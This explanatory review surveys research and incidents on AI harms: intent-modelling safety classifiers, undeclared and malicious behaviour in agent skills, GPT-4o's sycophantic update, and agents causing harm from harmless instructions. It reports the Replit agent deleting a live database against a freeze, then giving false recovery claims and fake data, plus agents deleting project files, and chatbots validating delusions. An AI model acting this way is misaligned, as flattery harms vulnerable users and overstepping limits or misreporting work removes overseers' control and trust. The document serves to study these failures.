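The opposite approach is to make the user's intent explicit. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) does this with safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests for a chatbot. The classifiers first write a sentence about what the user is trying to achieve, then label the request safe or harmful.

The training prompts were the hard cases from an existing safety collection, those that an earlier set of classifiers had rated between 35% and 65% likely to be harmful. Six university students described the user's intent in a sentence and judged whether the request was harmful, producing 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

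Ferrao and colleagues tried four ways of using these descriptions, the simplest of which was to train a model to imitate them. They measured performance with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of harmful requests a classifier catches with the share of flagged requests that are harmful. On two validation sets, a model that learned to write the intent before the label scored 0.750, compared with 0.668 for one that learned only the label.

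Another method taught the model to prefer the human description over its own mistaken ones. The selected runs raised the average score across five benchmarks from 0.792 to 0.812 or 0.809, depending on which kind of mistake the training targeted. But the averages over ten runs were only 0.795 and 0.786, so the benefit depended heavily on the run. A third method trained smaller models on a larger model's written reasoning, and including intent helped in 9 of 12 pairings.

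The best results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and is rewarded for good ones. Ferrao and colleagues compared a reward for the correct label with one that also required the stated intent to match the human description. Both versions of the model had to write out an intent, so the comparison measures only the effect of the extra reward.

| Benchmark | Label reward | Label and intent reward |
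|---|---|---|
| XSTest, which tests for needless suspicion | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| ToxicChat, from real conversations | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.798 | 0.809 |
| WildGuardTest, which includes disguised attacks | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| Average | 0.818 | 0.836 |

The largest gains were on XSTest and ToxicChat, where wrongly flagging innocent requests is a major problem. Performance fell slightly on WildGuardTest, so modelling intent may be more useful for clearing innocent users than for catching people who disguise what they want.

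The errors suggest why. One prompt used a cover story, asking for a chemistry professor's lecture on a fictional substance that resembled a real poison. The imitation-trained classifier gave that story as the user's intent and labelled the prompt safe. It also wrongly flagged a user who had only asked whether the chatbot was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. When someone asked the chatbot to impersonate a data scientist, two of the classifiers described the intent in the same words, but one called it harmful and the other safe.

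The human descriptions have limits too. The students saw only the prompt and were instructed not to guess at motives that the text didn't support, so they recorded the goal that the words express, which a competent liar can control. They agreed moderately on whether a prompt was harmful (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although these were deliberately difficult cases.

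### Careless or malicious code

Software reviewers face a similar problem when they have a developer's code but can't ask what the developer intended. Agents can install "skills", add-on packages of code and written instructions for tasks such as editing presentations. A skill may do things that its description doesn't mention, because the developer was either careless or hiding something.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compares the declared and actual behaviour of 49,943 skills from the public OpenClaw registry. It uses a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files and sending passwords, and finds 250,706 mismatches. It classifies 163,754 of these by intent, attributing 81.1% to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent.

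The classification began with 15 rules, applied in order until one matched. One rule labelled a skill as credential theft if it had undeclared access to credentials and sent data over the network. Another labelled a declared but unused ability as over-engineering or a documentation error. The rules settled 45.9% of cases. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified the rest, considering all of a skill's mismatches together because several innocent-looking abilities can add up to an attack.

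The scheme also had an ambiguous branch for behaviour that could be legitimate or suspicious depending on its purpose, and for cases with too little evidence. Wu and colleagues counted the 8,004 mismatches in this branch as non-adversarial. Without them, 80.1% of mismatches are non-adversarial and 19.9% are adversarial. If all of them were adversarial, the adversarial share would rise to about 24%, so most mismatches would still be non-adversarial.

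It is less clear whether the other labels are right. Two annotators checked a sample of 150 mismatches, but only to see whether the evidence showed that a skill had the capability. They did not check the intent labels. The analysis also doesn't record where a skill sends data, so a weather skill that sends its access key to its own weather service without declaring it could look like one that sends the key to a thief.

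"Developer oversight" is also a broad category. A developer who copied a template without reading it might be negligent or reckless, and a patient attacker might make a dangerous permission look like a leftover. Wu and colleagues say their labels describe the software, not the developer's state of mind. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with their summary that the mismatches are mostly oversight rather than malice.

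In a separate test on 906 skills with known labels, their system for detecting malicious skills wrongly flagged 11 of 502 harmless skills and missed 16 of 44 real malicious ones. Another real malicious skill, a presentation editor, had a hidden line of code that gave an outsider control of the computer. The language model judged it safe, and the system caught it only because a fixed rule overrode that judgement.

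### The nurse and the poisoner

Suppose a nurse asks how much of a common medicine would be dangerous for a frail patient, and a poisoner sends the same message. No classifier can distinguish them by the text alone. Mentioning her job helps the nurse only a little, because the poisoner can claim the same one. A safe completion might give both of them general warnings and suggest asking a pharmacist. The poisoner learns little, but the nurse doesn't get the answer she needs. A system that accepted her claim would give her that answer, but it would also give it to any poisoner who made the same claim.

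How useful it is to estimate a user's intent depends largely on the stakes. If one in a thousand people who ask about locks is a burglar, refusing to answer turns away 999 other people and only inconveniences the burglar, who can probably find a video instead. If instructions could kill thousands, one malicious user in a million may be reason enough to withhold them from everybody. Estimating intent is most useful between these extremes, especially when there is evidence beyond the user's word. For instance, a hospital that provides a chatbot only to its clinical staff has already checked who they are.

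OpenAI has since made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its Model Spec, in the October 2026 version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. This mostly concerns understanding what people want, not deciding whether to trust them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi notes that under the new version, models should also seek clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed. Asking whether the locked door is the user's own would help an honest person get a better answer, but a burglar would lie.

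False suspicion mostly harms honest users, because they may give up after a refusal, while malicious users have good reason to reword the request and try again. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help users get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. Even when this required no dangerous knowledge, the models helped in only 40.4% of cases. They helped in 7.1% of cases for the comparison rules, so they took some account of whether a rule deserved to be followed.

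Wrongly trusting someone mainly harms other people, such as the poisoner's victim or everyone who installs a malicious skill. Safe completions limit this damage by giving everyone less information, but they don't protect users who ask in good faith and are harmed by a model's flattery. With skills, a false accusation can also damage a developer's reputation and drive away their users. If the detector's error rate of 11 in 502 held across the OpenClaw registry, the detector would flag about a thousand harmless skills. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that any such system let developers appeal.

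## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, noticeably more sycophantic. The company withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. According to the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

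*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg. A user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry, and ChatGPT wrote some. This user was testing the system, but someone with the disorder could have made the same request and received similar affirmations.

### From training to withdrawal

OpenAI first trains a ChatGPT model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's own answers on criteria such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

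The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of its users and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

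The updated model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Results from the offline tests, which use prepared questions and no live users, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results with the old version's, people seemed to like the update.

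The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good test results and happy users, and decided to launch. It later described this as the wrong call.

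The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on such a test by flattering them. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent, since nobody had trained the model to please the testers.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had realized that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

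OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in calling the episode an oversight. Still, OpenAI would be unlikely to have withdrawn the update after four days if it had wanted a model that flattered users. It is harder to say how careless the launch was. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, which suggests recklessness. But if nobody connected the testers' unease with that risk, the launch is better described as negligent. Courts face similar questions in lawsuits over the deaths of chatbot users.

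### How approval becomes flattery

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job for a weak business idea. One answer might be that few people would buy the product, and another that the idea is brilliant. Users give the second kind of answer a thumbs-up more often, partly because they rate it before trying to sell anything. Training on these ratings then makes similar answers more likely for everyone, including people with more at stake, even if nobody asks for flattery or notices it.

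Several changes that each look harmless could together produce this result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of a quality score and a user approval score, and each change to the training adds 0.15 to the weight on approval. The frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while the flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Reward for frank answer | Reward for flattering answer |
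|---|---|---|
| 0.20, before any change | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.35, after one change | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.65, after three changes | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Any one change leaves the frank answer well ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead, so a developer who tests the changes separately would miss the problem. In the real update, changes to memory and data would not have acted on the reward this directly, but OpenAI suspects a combined effect of this general kind. A weighted average also lets high approval make up for poor quality more easily than multiplying the scores would, as safe-completion training does.

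*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of the same tension at another company, Anthropic. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with Claude that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and so can supply the reward in training. Although it was trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes favoured the riskier ones.

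Some users who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given on the day cannot reflect regret that comes a week later. But Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings may instead be high because people have a robust wish to defer to someone else.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. That sounds like a motive, but training could make agreeable answers more likely without the model representing anyone's approval. Training could also produce a model that works out what each user hopes to hear. Both models might write identical answers, so the flattery alone doesn't show which kind OpenAI had built.

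The episode is the clearest case of cooperative harm because everyone's aims were compatible and GPT-4o gave users the encouragement they asked for. OpenAI wanted satisfied users, and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. No attacker was involved, and the model did not misread the request or take a drastic step that nobody ordered.

The harm also depends on both sides of the conversation. When a user brings a doubtful belief or plan and the model endorses it, the user can become more confident in the next message, which gives the model more to endorse. OpenAI did not intend to launch such a model. The conversations that followed were cooperative, so a safety test for malicious users would not be expected to flag them.

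### Why a single prompt is not enough

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues argue that most safety tests are unsuited to harms of this kind. A typical test sends a model one prompt and grades the answer, and tests that run over several turns usually assume a malicious user. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish misuse from unintended harm, which may fall on the user or on someone else. For example, a person might rely on an empathetic chatbot and put off seeing a professional, or an employer might trust a model's biased judgement and unfairly reject an applicant.

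They argue in part that a pattern of answers over time can be harmful even when each answer is acceptable. If a user has quarrelled with a friend, saying that their hurt is understandable is ordinary kindness. Saying so every evening for a month, about every friend, could contribute to the user losing all their friends. Other behaviour appears only after several turns. In an earlier study that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, models' expressions of selfhood, emotion or relationship appeared disproportionately later in the conversation.

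Standard tests also treat all users alike, although a model may respond differently to someone who is distressed or who treats it as a friend. A grader who reads only the answer can tell whether it is warm, but not whether it made the user dependent. Researchers have to measure changes in people's beliefs, feelings or behaviour to find that out.

Simulated users can help with the problem of time. A second language model might play a person who has begun to suspect the neighbours of following them and grows surer whenever anyone agrees. It talks to the chatbot for perhaps thirty turns and adapts to each reply, while a grader records whether the chatbot questions the belief, suggests help or adds new details to the story. Evaluators can repeat this thousands of times without putting a distressed person at risk. But a simulated user cannot become lonelier or more deluded, so the test measures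 the chatbot's behaviour but not its effect on real users. Simulations also tend to misrepresent marginalised groups.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results from tests for delusion and dependence, each using more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The dependence test measures whether the model avoids answers that encourage an exclusive attachment to it at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. On this test, an automated grader rated 97% of an updated GPT-5's responses as meeting OpenAI's standard, compared with 50% for the previous version. On conversations about psychosis, mania and related problems, the figures were 92% and 27%.

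These gains are probably real, but the scores may exaggerate them. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and used them both to train the model and to measure its progress, so a high score partly means that the model has learned the guides. Mental health clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o and found 42% fewer undesired answers on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on the other mental health conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% is more precise than the experts' judgment of what makes a good answer.

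In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Three months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described training that helps ChatGPT connect warning signs that are far apart. If a user shows signs of serious danger in one conversation, the system can keep a short factual note and consult it in later conversations for a limited time.

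OpenAI tested this on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses across linked conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Within one long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. The announcement does not give the starting rates, so the model could still have been failing often. The tests also concern acute danger, so a model could pass them and still flatter users about their business plans.

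### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied the effect on people directly in a randomised controlled trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The analysis covered 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice) and a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice). They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

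The assigned topics and voices had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This does not show that the extra use harmed them, since people who are already lonely may seek out a chatbot more. Participants who trusted ChatGPT more or found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent on it.

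Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used a chatbot with people who played word games. Both groups did their activity for at least ten minutes on most days for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one week and after two, chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially than the word-game players.

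Neither trial randomly assigned people to a more or less flattering chatbot, which would have tested sycophancy directly. The OpenAI and MIT trial also ended before the April update.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same 981 people, did find that the assigned topic affected whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants answered separately for AI and for a human, so they could choose both. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over the month, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

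| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Because topics were assigned at random, this is better evidence of cause than the finding about heavy users. The groups differed somewhat at the start, but Shi and colleagues allowed for this. Compared with the non-personal group, both other groups showed a significant increase in preference for AI, but only the personal group showed a significant drop in choosing a human.

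They also found that participants whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose it afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate of validation was associated with roughly double the odds of choosing it. This is consistent with flattery attracting people, but it is only a correlation. People with more painful things to say probably get more validation and may have other reasons to prefer a chatbot.

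The people in the trial were also unusually persistent. Of the 2,539 who enrolled, 1,394 completed the four weeks. The analysis kept only 39% of enrollees, excluding people for reasons that included skipping daily tasks or surveys and using ChatGPT too little. If the people who fared worst were more likely to drop out, the trial would have missed them. The trial found a change in what people said they would choose, but nobody checked whether they later confided less in their friends.

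### Rare events in real traffic

If something affects one person in a thousand, a trial of 981 people would include about one case on average. Only the companies that run chatbots have enough conversations to count such events. The table gives OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 and those of Sharma and colleagues from a week in December 2025.

| Company | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
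| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% of messages |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages |
| Anthropic | Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
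| Anthropic | Severe vulnerability in the user | about 0.3% of conversations |
| Anthropic | Signs that the user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% of conversations |
| Anthropic | Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% of conversations |

ChatGPT has roughly 800 million weekly users, so OpenAI's figures come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

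These are counts of people who show signs of distress to ChatGPT, whatever caused it. Many would have been unwell without a chatbot, and some may have got good advice from it. The figures also leave out people who are becoming dependent but write nothing that reveals it. Only the attachment figure concerns something that ChatGPT plausibly helped cause.

Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately. Suppose that one user in 10,000 has a condition, and a detector is right 99% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flag 9,999 others. Small detection errors can therefore greatly change the count, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

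Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring cooperative harm. They started with 1.5 million consumer conversations. One Claude model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. They call it *disempowerment* when a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Since a person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, the ratings mainly measure the potential for disempowerment.

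About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. The most common mechanism at the moderate and severe levels was sycophantic validation. In one group of conversations, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated ordinary coincidences as proof. Users usually sought confirmation and built on it, and most of the patterns escalated as the conversation went on, which a test that stopped after one answer would have missed.

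The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A person who mostly asks a chatbot about their marriage therefore faces a much higher risk than average.

Sharma and colleagues think they probably undercounted cases of actual distortion, because people who act on bad advice often do not come back to say so. Their first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. And because they could look only at single conversations, they could not track dependence that grew over months.

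Other errors could push the numbers up or down. The ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of checked cases, but the scale had only four levels, and a case rated "moderate" by one could have been rated "severe" by the other. Severe cases are so rare that misclassifying a small number of moderate ones could change the severe rate considerably.

In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Claude may have changed, or the mix of users who leave feedback may have.

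### The price of studying people

The strongest practical objection to interactive evaluation is that it takes a lot of time and many participants. The OpenAI and MIT trial needed four weeks and more than 2,500 recruits to get 981 usable participants. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and could not easily have run such a trial for each of them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using human experiments to establish which model behaviours affect people, then using quick automated tests to check new models for those behaviours. This would work for a while, but once developers train models to pass the automated tests, the results may stop predicting the effect on people, just as thumbs-up ratings stopped being a good sign of quality.

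The cleanest experiment would give a flattering chatbot to half of a group of vulnerable users for several months, but no responsible ethics board should approve it. Researchers can use simulated users instead, but these cannot be harmed, so researchers still have to show that what upsets or misleads a real person has the same effect in the simulation. Meanwhile, companies expose people to untested changes whenever they launch an update. The April release reached far more people than any trial would have, and nobody had asked for their informed consent to an experiment.

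No single method establishes cause well under realistic conditions. Chat logs record real behaviour, but researchers can't tell from them what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Researchers can test this in trials, but only for the people who stay in them and under the conditions they are willing to assign. Combining the two methods helps because, if a behaviour such as validation shifts preferences in a trial and also precedes regret in the logs, it is harder to attribute both results to the kind of people who use chatbots.

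Calling a conversation harmful when the user enjoyed it also risks paternalism, because someone has to decide that they know better than the user. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to tell people who prefer AI to human company that they deserve connection with others too. This could help someone who is drifting away from their friends, but a housebound person with few visitors might find it patronising. Calling the trial's shift towards confiding in AI harmful could be paternalistic too. In separate experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who had a five-minute conversation with an AI rated its emotional support higher than they had expected, including those who had asked for a human. Some participants in the trial may likewise have learned that a chatbot was better at this than they had thought.

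Sharma and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by judging each conversation against the user's own values, and they do not treat deferring to a chatbot as harmful in itself. OpenAI also respects what users want by promising to let them choose the chatbot's personality, but the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot may be the most likely to choose one. A better check would be to ask users again after they have acted on the advice, since by then the person with the business idea knows whether anyone bought the product. This check would work less well for someone who believes the neighbours are following them, because they may still be grateful to the chatbot for agreeing.

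## Harm from agents given harmless instructions

An agent with access to a company's files can do harm with one command, whereas a flattering chatbot does it gradually, by influencing what people believe and decide. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He described what he wanted in plain English and the agent wrote the code. The project's standing instructions, which the agent later quoted back to him, barred any change without his explicit permission. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) recounts that the agent then ran a command that wiped the database. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the live database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

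At first the agent reported only that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin's question, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent admitted running unauthorised commands, wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and called the deletion a catastrophic failure. It also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he tried it anyway and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback covers database changes.

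The agent's confession that it "panicked", which suggests that fear overrode its judgement, is poor evidence of why it acted. The agent was answering a user who had already accused it. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke notes that Lemkin pressed the agent hard enough to ask for an apology letter, and argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a bad idea. Models also give varying answers about their own capabilities when asked the same question repeatedly, according to Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025).

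The empty queries may be a better clue. If the agent believed the database was already empty, it could have considered a reset harmless. It would then have broken the freeze deliberately but lost the data by mistake. Unlike an apology written afterwards, a log of what the agent had read before running the command would help settle this.

"Lied" has a similar problem, since a liar has to believe that the statement is false. Lemkin himself thought the agent might have made up its answer about the rollback or might not have known that recovery was possible. The claim also made the incident look worse than it was, which would be an odd lie for an agent covering its tracks. His other complaints fit the word better. He said that the agent had hidden bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and it filled one database with 4,000 records of fictional people. (His much-repeated eleven warnings in capital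 letters appear in The Register's report beside these fake records, not the deletion.)

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin's company had not realised that the two databases were the same, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

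### A search for dangerous wording

One incident can't show how readily other agents would do the same. In February 2026, researchers at Ohio State University and elsewhere published a systematic search for such failures. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, define an unintended behaviour as unsafe behaviour that deviates from what the user intended and arises from harmless inputs, without anyone manipulating the agent. Three of their criteria follow from this:

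- The agent departs from the user's intent, including limits that the user never spelled out but would reasonably expect.
- The instruction and the surroundings are harmless, which rules out malicious requests and prompt injection.
- The agent breaches a safety constraint, for example by exposing private data, corrupting files or making a system unusable.

They add a fourth criterion, that the behaviour must be more than a general mistake. The agent has to direct its effort towards the harmful outcome. "Unintended" therefore refers to the user's intent, while this criterion requires something close to intent in the agent.

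Their system, AutoElicit, starts from ordinary tasks in OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks for testing agents. A language model looks at a task, proposes a harm that could plausibly happen along the way, and slightly rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely, for example by leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion. Three other models score each proposal, and the system discards low-scoring ones. This left 361 starting points, which the researchers call seeds, based on 66 tasks.

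Before each run, a panel of models checks that the reworded instruction still sounds like a real user, keeps the original goal and has a safe interpretation. The agent under test then carries out the task on a virtual computer. One model summarises what happened and another judges whether the agent did harm. If the agent did no harm, a model analyses the failed attempts and rewords the instruction again, for up to ten rounds.

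One successful rewording asked the agent to "clean up any untracked files and build artifacts", make the project ready for release, and push the changes to a shared server. The project used Git, a program that records the history of a set of files. Git calls a file untracked until someone tells Git to record it, and nobody had done that for any file in this project. The agent noticed that every file was untracked, then ran a command that permanently deleted them all and pushed an empty update.

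Someone who wants a project ready for release wants to keep its files, so the agent departed from the user's intent when it deleted them. Nothing in the request was malicious, and losing all the files is a clear breach of safety. But the user did literally ask the agent to clear out untracked files. Jones and colleagues told their human reviewers to reject cases in which the instruction left no reasonable safe path. In this case, the agent could have recorded the source files before deleting the leftovers, or asked the user. The case is still close to cooperative harm, because the user didn't know what "untracked" covered, the agent took the word literally, and both contributed to the loss.

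The table gives the share of seeds from which the search found harm, with GPT-5 doing the rewording. Operator is OpenAI's computer-use agent.

| Agent | System tasks, such as managing files | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 86.7% |

About one in ten of the Haiku seeds led to harm that the automated judge rated high or critical. Most of the other harm was rated low or medium. The higher figures for Opus don't show that it is more dangerous than Haiku, because Jones and colleagues tested Opus on a sample of only 120 seeds. For Haiku and Operator, but not for Opus, they also excluded tasks that had already gone wrong in the original wording.

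Human reviewers upheld 79.5% of the 166 successes they checked, and found one missed harm among 50 runs the judge had marked safe. Review made a larger difference on 30 system-task seeds chosen because they had produced the worst harm with Haiku, where it lowered Opus 4.5's automated success rate from 93.3% to 56.7%. The newer Opus 4.6 still did harm on 80% of the system-task seeds, by the automated count.

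An agent that behaves erratically will eventually do harm if someone keeps rerunning it, however its instructions are worded. To guard against this, Jones and colleagues ran the original tasks five times each and kept only those with no harm. This check is fairly weak, because an agent that does harm in one run out of ten would still pass it 59% of the time. Rerunning 152 successful rewordings with Haiku gives stronger evidence. Haiku did harm in 57.6% of those runs, which is far too often to be bad luck, so the wording does matter.

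Wordings that lead one agent to do harm can also lead others to do it. When the researchers gave 117 verified instructions to seven other agents, the share on which an agent did harm at least once in three tries ranged from 35.0% to 53.8%. The recurring phrases are mundane, such as a request to "clean up" that doesn't say what to clean up, or a request to make sure that permissions don't block the user later. Agents responded by deleting source files or making files accessible to everyone on the machine.

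### Misbehaviour or a slip

Jones and colleagues illustrate their fourth criterion with an agent that knows the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save, which they call a general mistake. In a contrasting case, which they count as unintended behaviour, an agent asked to set up one restricted account changed the login security of the whole machine because it misread the request as requiring this. They make this distinction because they expect better models to misclick less, and they don't want a safety test to reward progress that would have happened anyway.

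But reading a request correctly is also a skill, and models improve at it. The study's distinction is between errors in carrying out a plan and errors in choosing one. We would normally say that a person who misread a request in the same way had made an honest mistake. So "deliberate" in this study means little more than "carried out as planned".

The reviewers were told to look for more than that. They had to read the agent's chain of thought and decide whether the harmful behaviour was "an intended goal", and any reasoning that suggested deliberate action towards it was enough. With the Git project, the answer depends on how the behaviour is described. The agent plainly set out to delete the untracked files, but nothing suggests that it set out to destroy the project. It did notice that every file was untracked, which is some evidence that it could foresee the result.

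A grader can compare the agent's written plan with its action to tell whether it did what it planned, without taking a view on whether a model can want anything. To judge whether the harm itself was a goal, the grader has to decide what the agent intended. The Delete button case is easy only because the plan and the action differ.

In practice the criterion excluded very little. The reviewers agreed unanimously on it in 99% of cases, and it was a factor in only about four of the 34 successes they rejected. They disagreed much more about whether a behaviour was harmful, which was also the most common reason for rejection, so the hard judgements were mostly about the user's wishes rather than the agent's.

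The criterion could hardly apply to Operator, which doesn't write out its reasoning. Its 81.6% may therefore include some slips that a reader of its reasoning would have excluded. Jones and colleagues call written reasoning an imperfect proxy.

### Benchmarks that draw the line elsewhere

Research on this kind of failure goes back at least to ToolEmu (2023), which gave agents underspecified requests while a language model simulated their tools in text. OS-Harm (2025) ran such tests on a realistic desktop and grouped them into deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection by a third party, and misbehaviour by the model.

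OS-Harm's third category includes some of what Jones and colleagues exclude. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Just Do It!?* as covering occasional mistakes caused by limited capabilities or flawed reasoning. The agent that clicks Delete instead of Save could count as misbehaving under OS-Harm, so rates of "misbehaviour" from the two projects would not measure the same thing.

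Shayegani and colleagues' benchmark, BLIND-ACT, tests for what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a task whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible. Its 90 tasks are split equally into three groups. In the first, the context makes the request dangerous, as when a user asks the agent to post the contents of a text file that turns out to contain a violent threat. Tasks in the second group are ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to run "a script" that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts, and the agent runs one without reading it and deletes everything. Tasks in the third group are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

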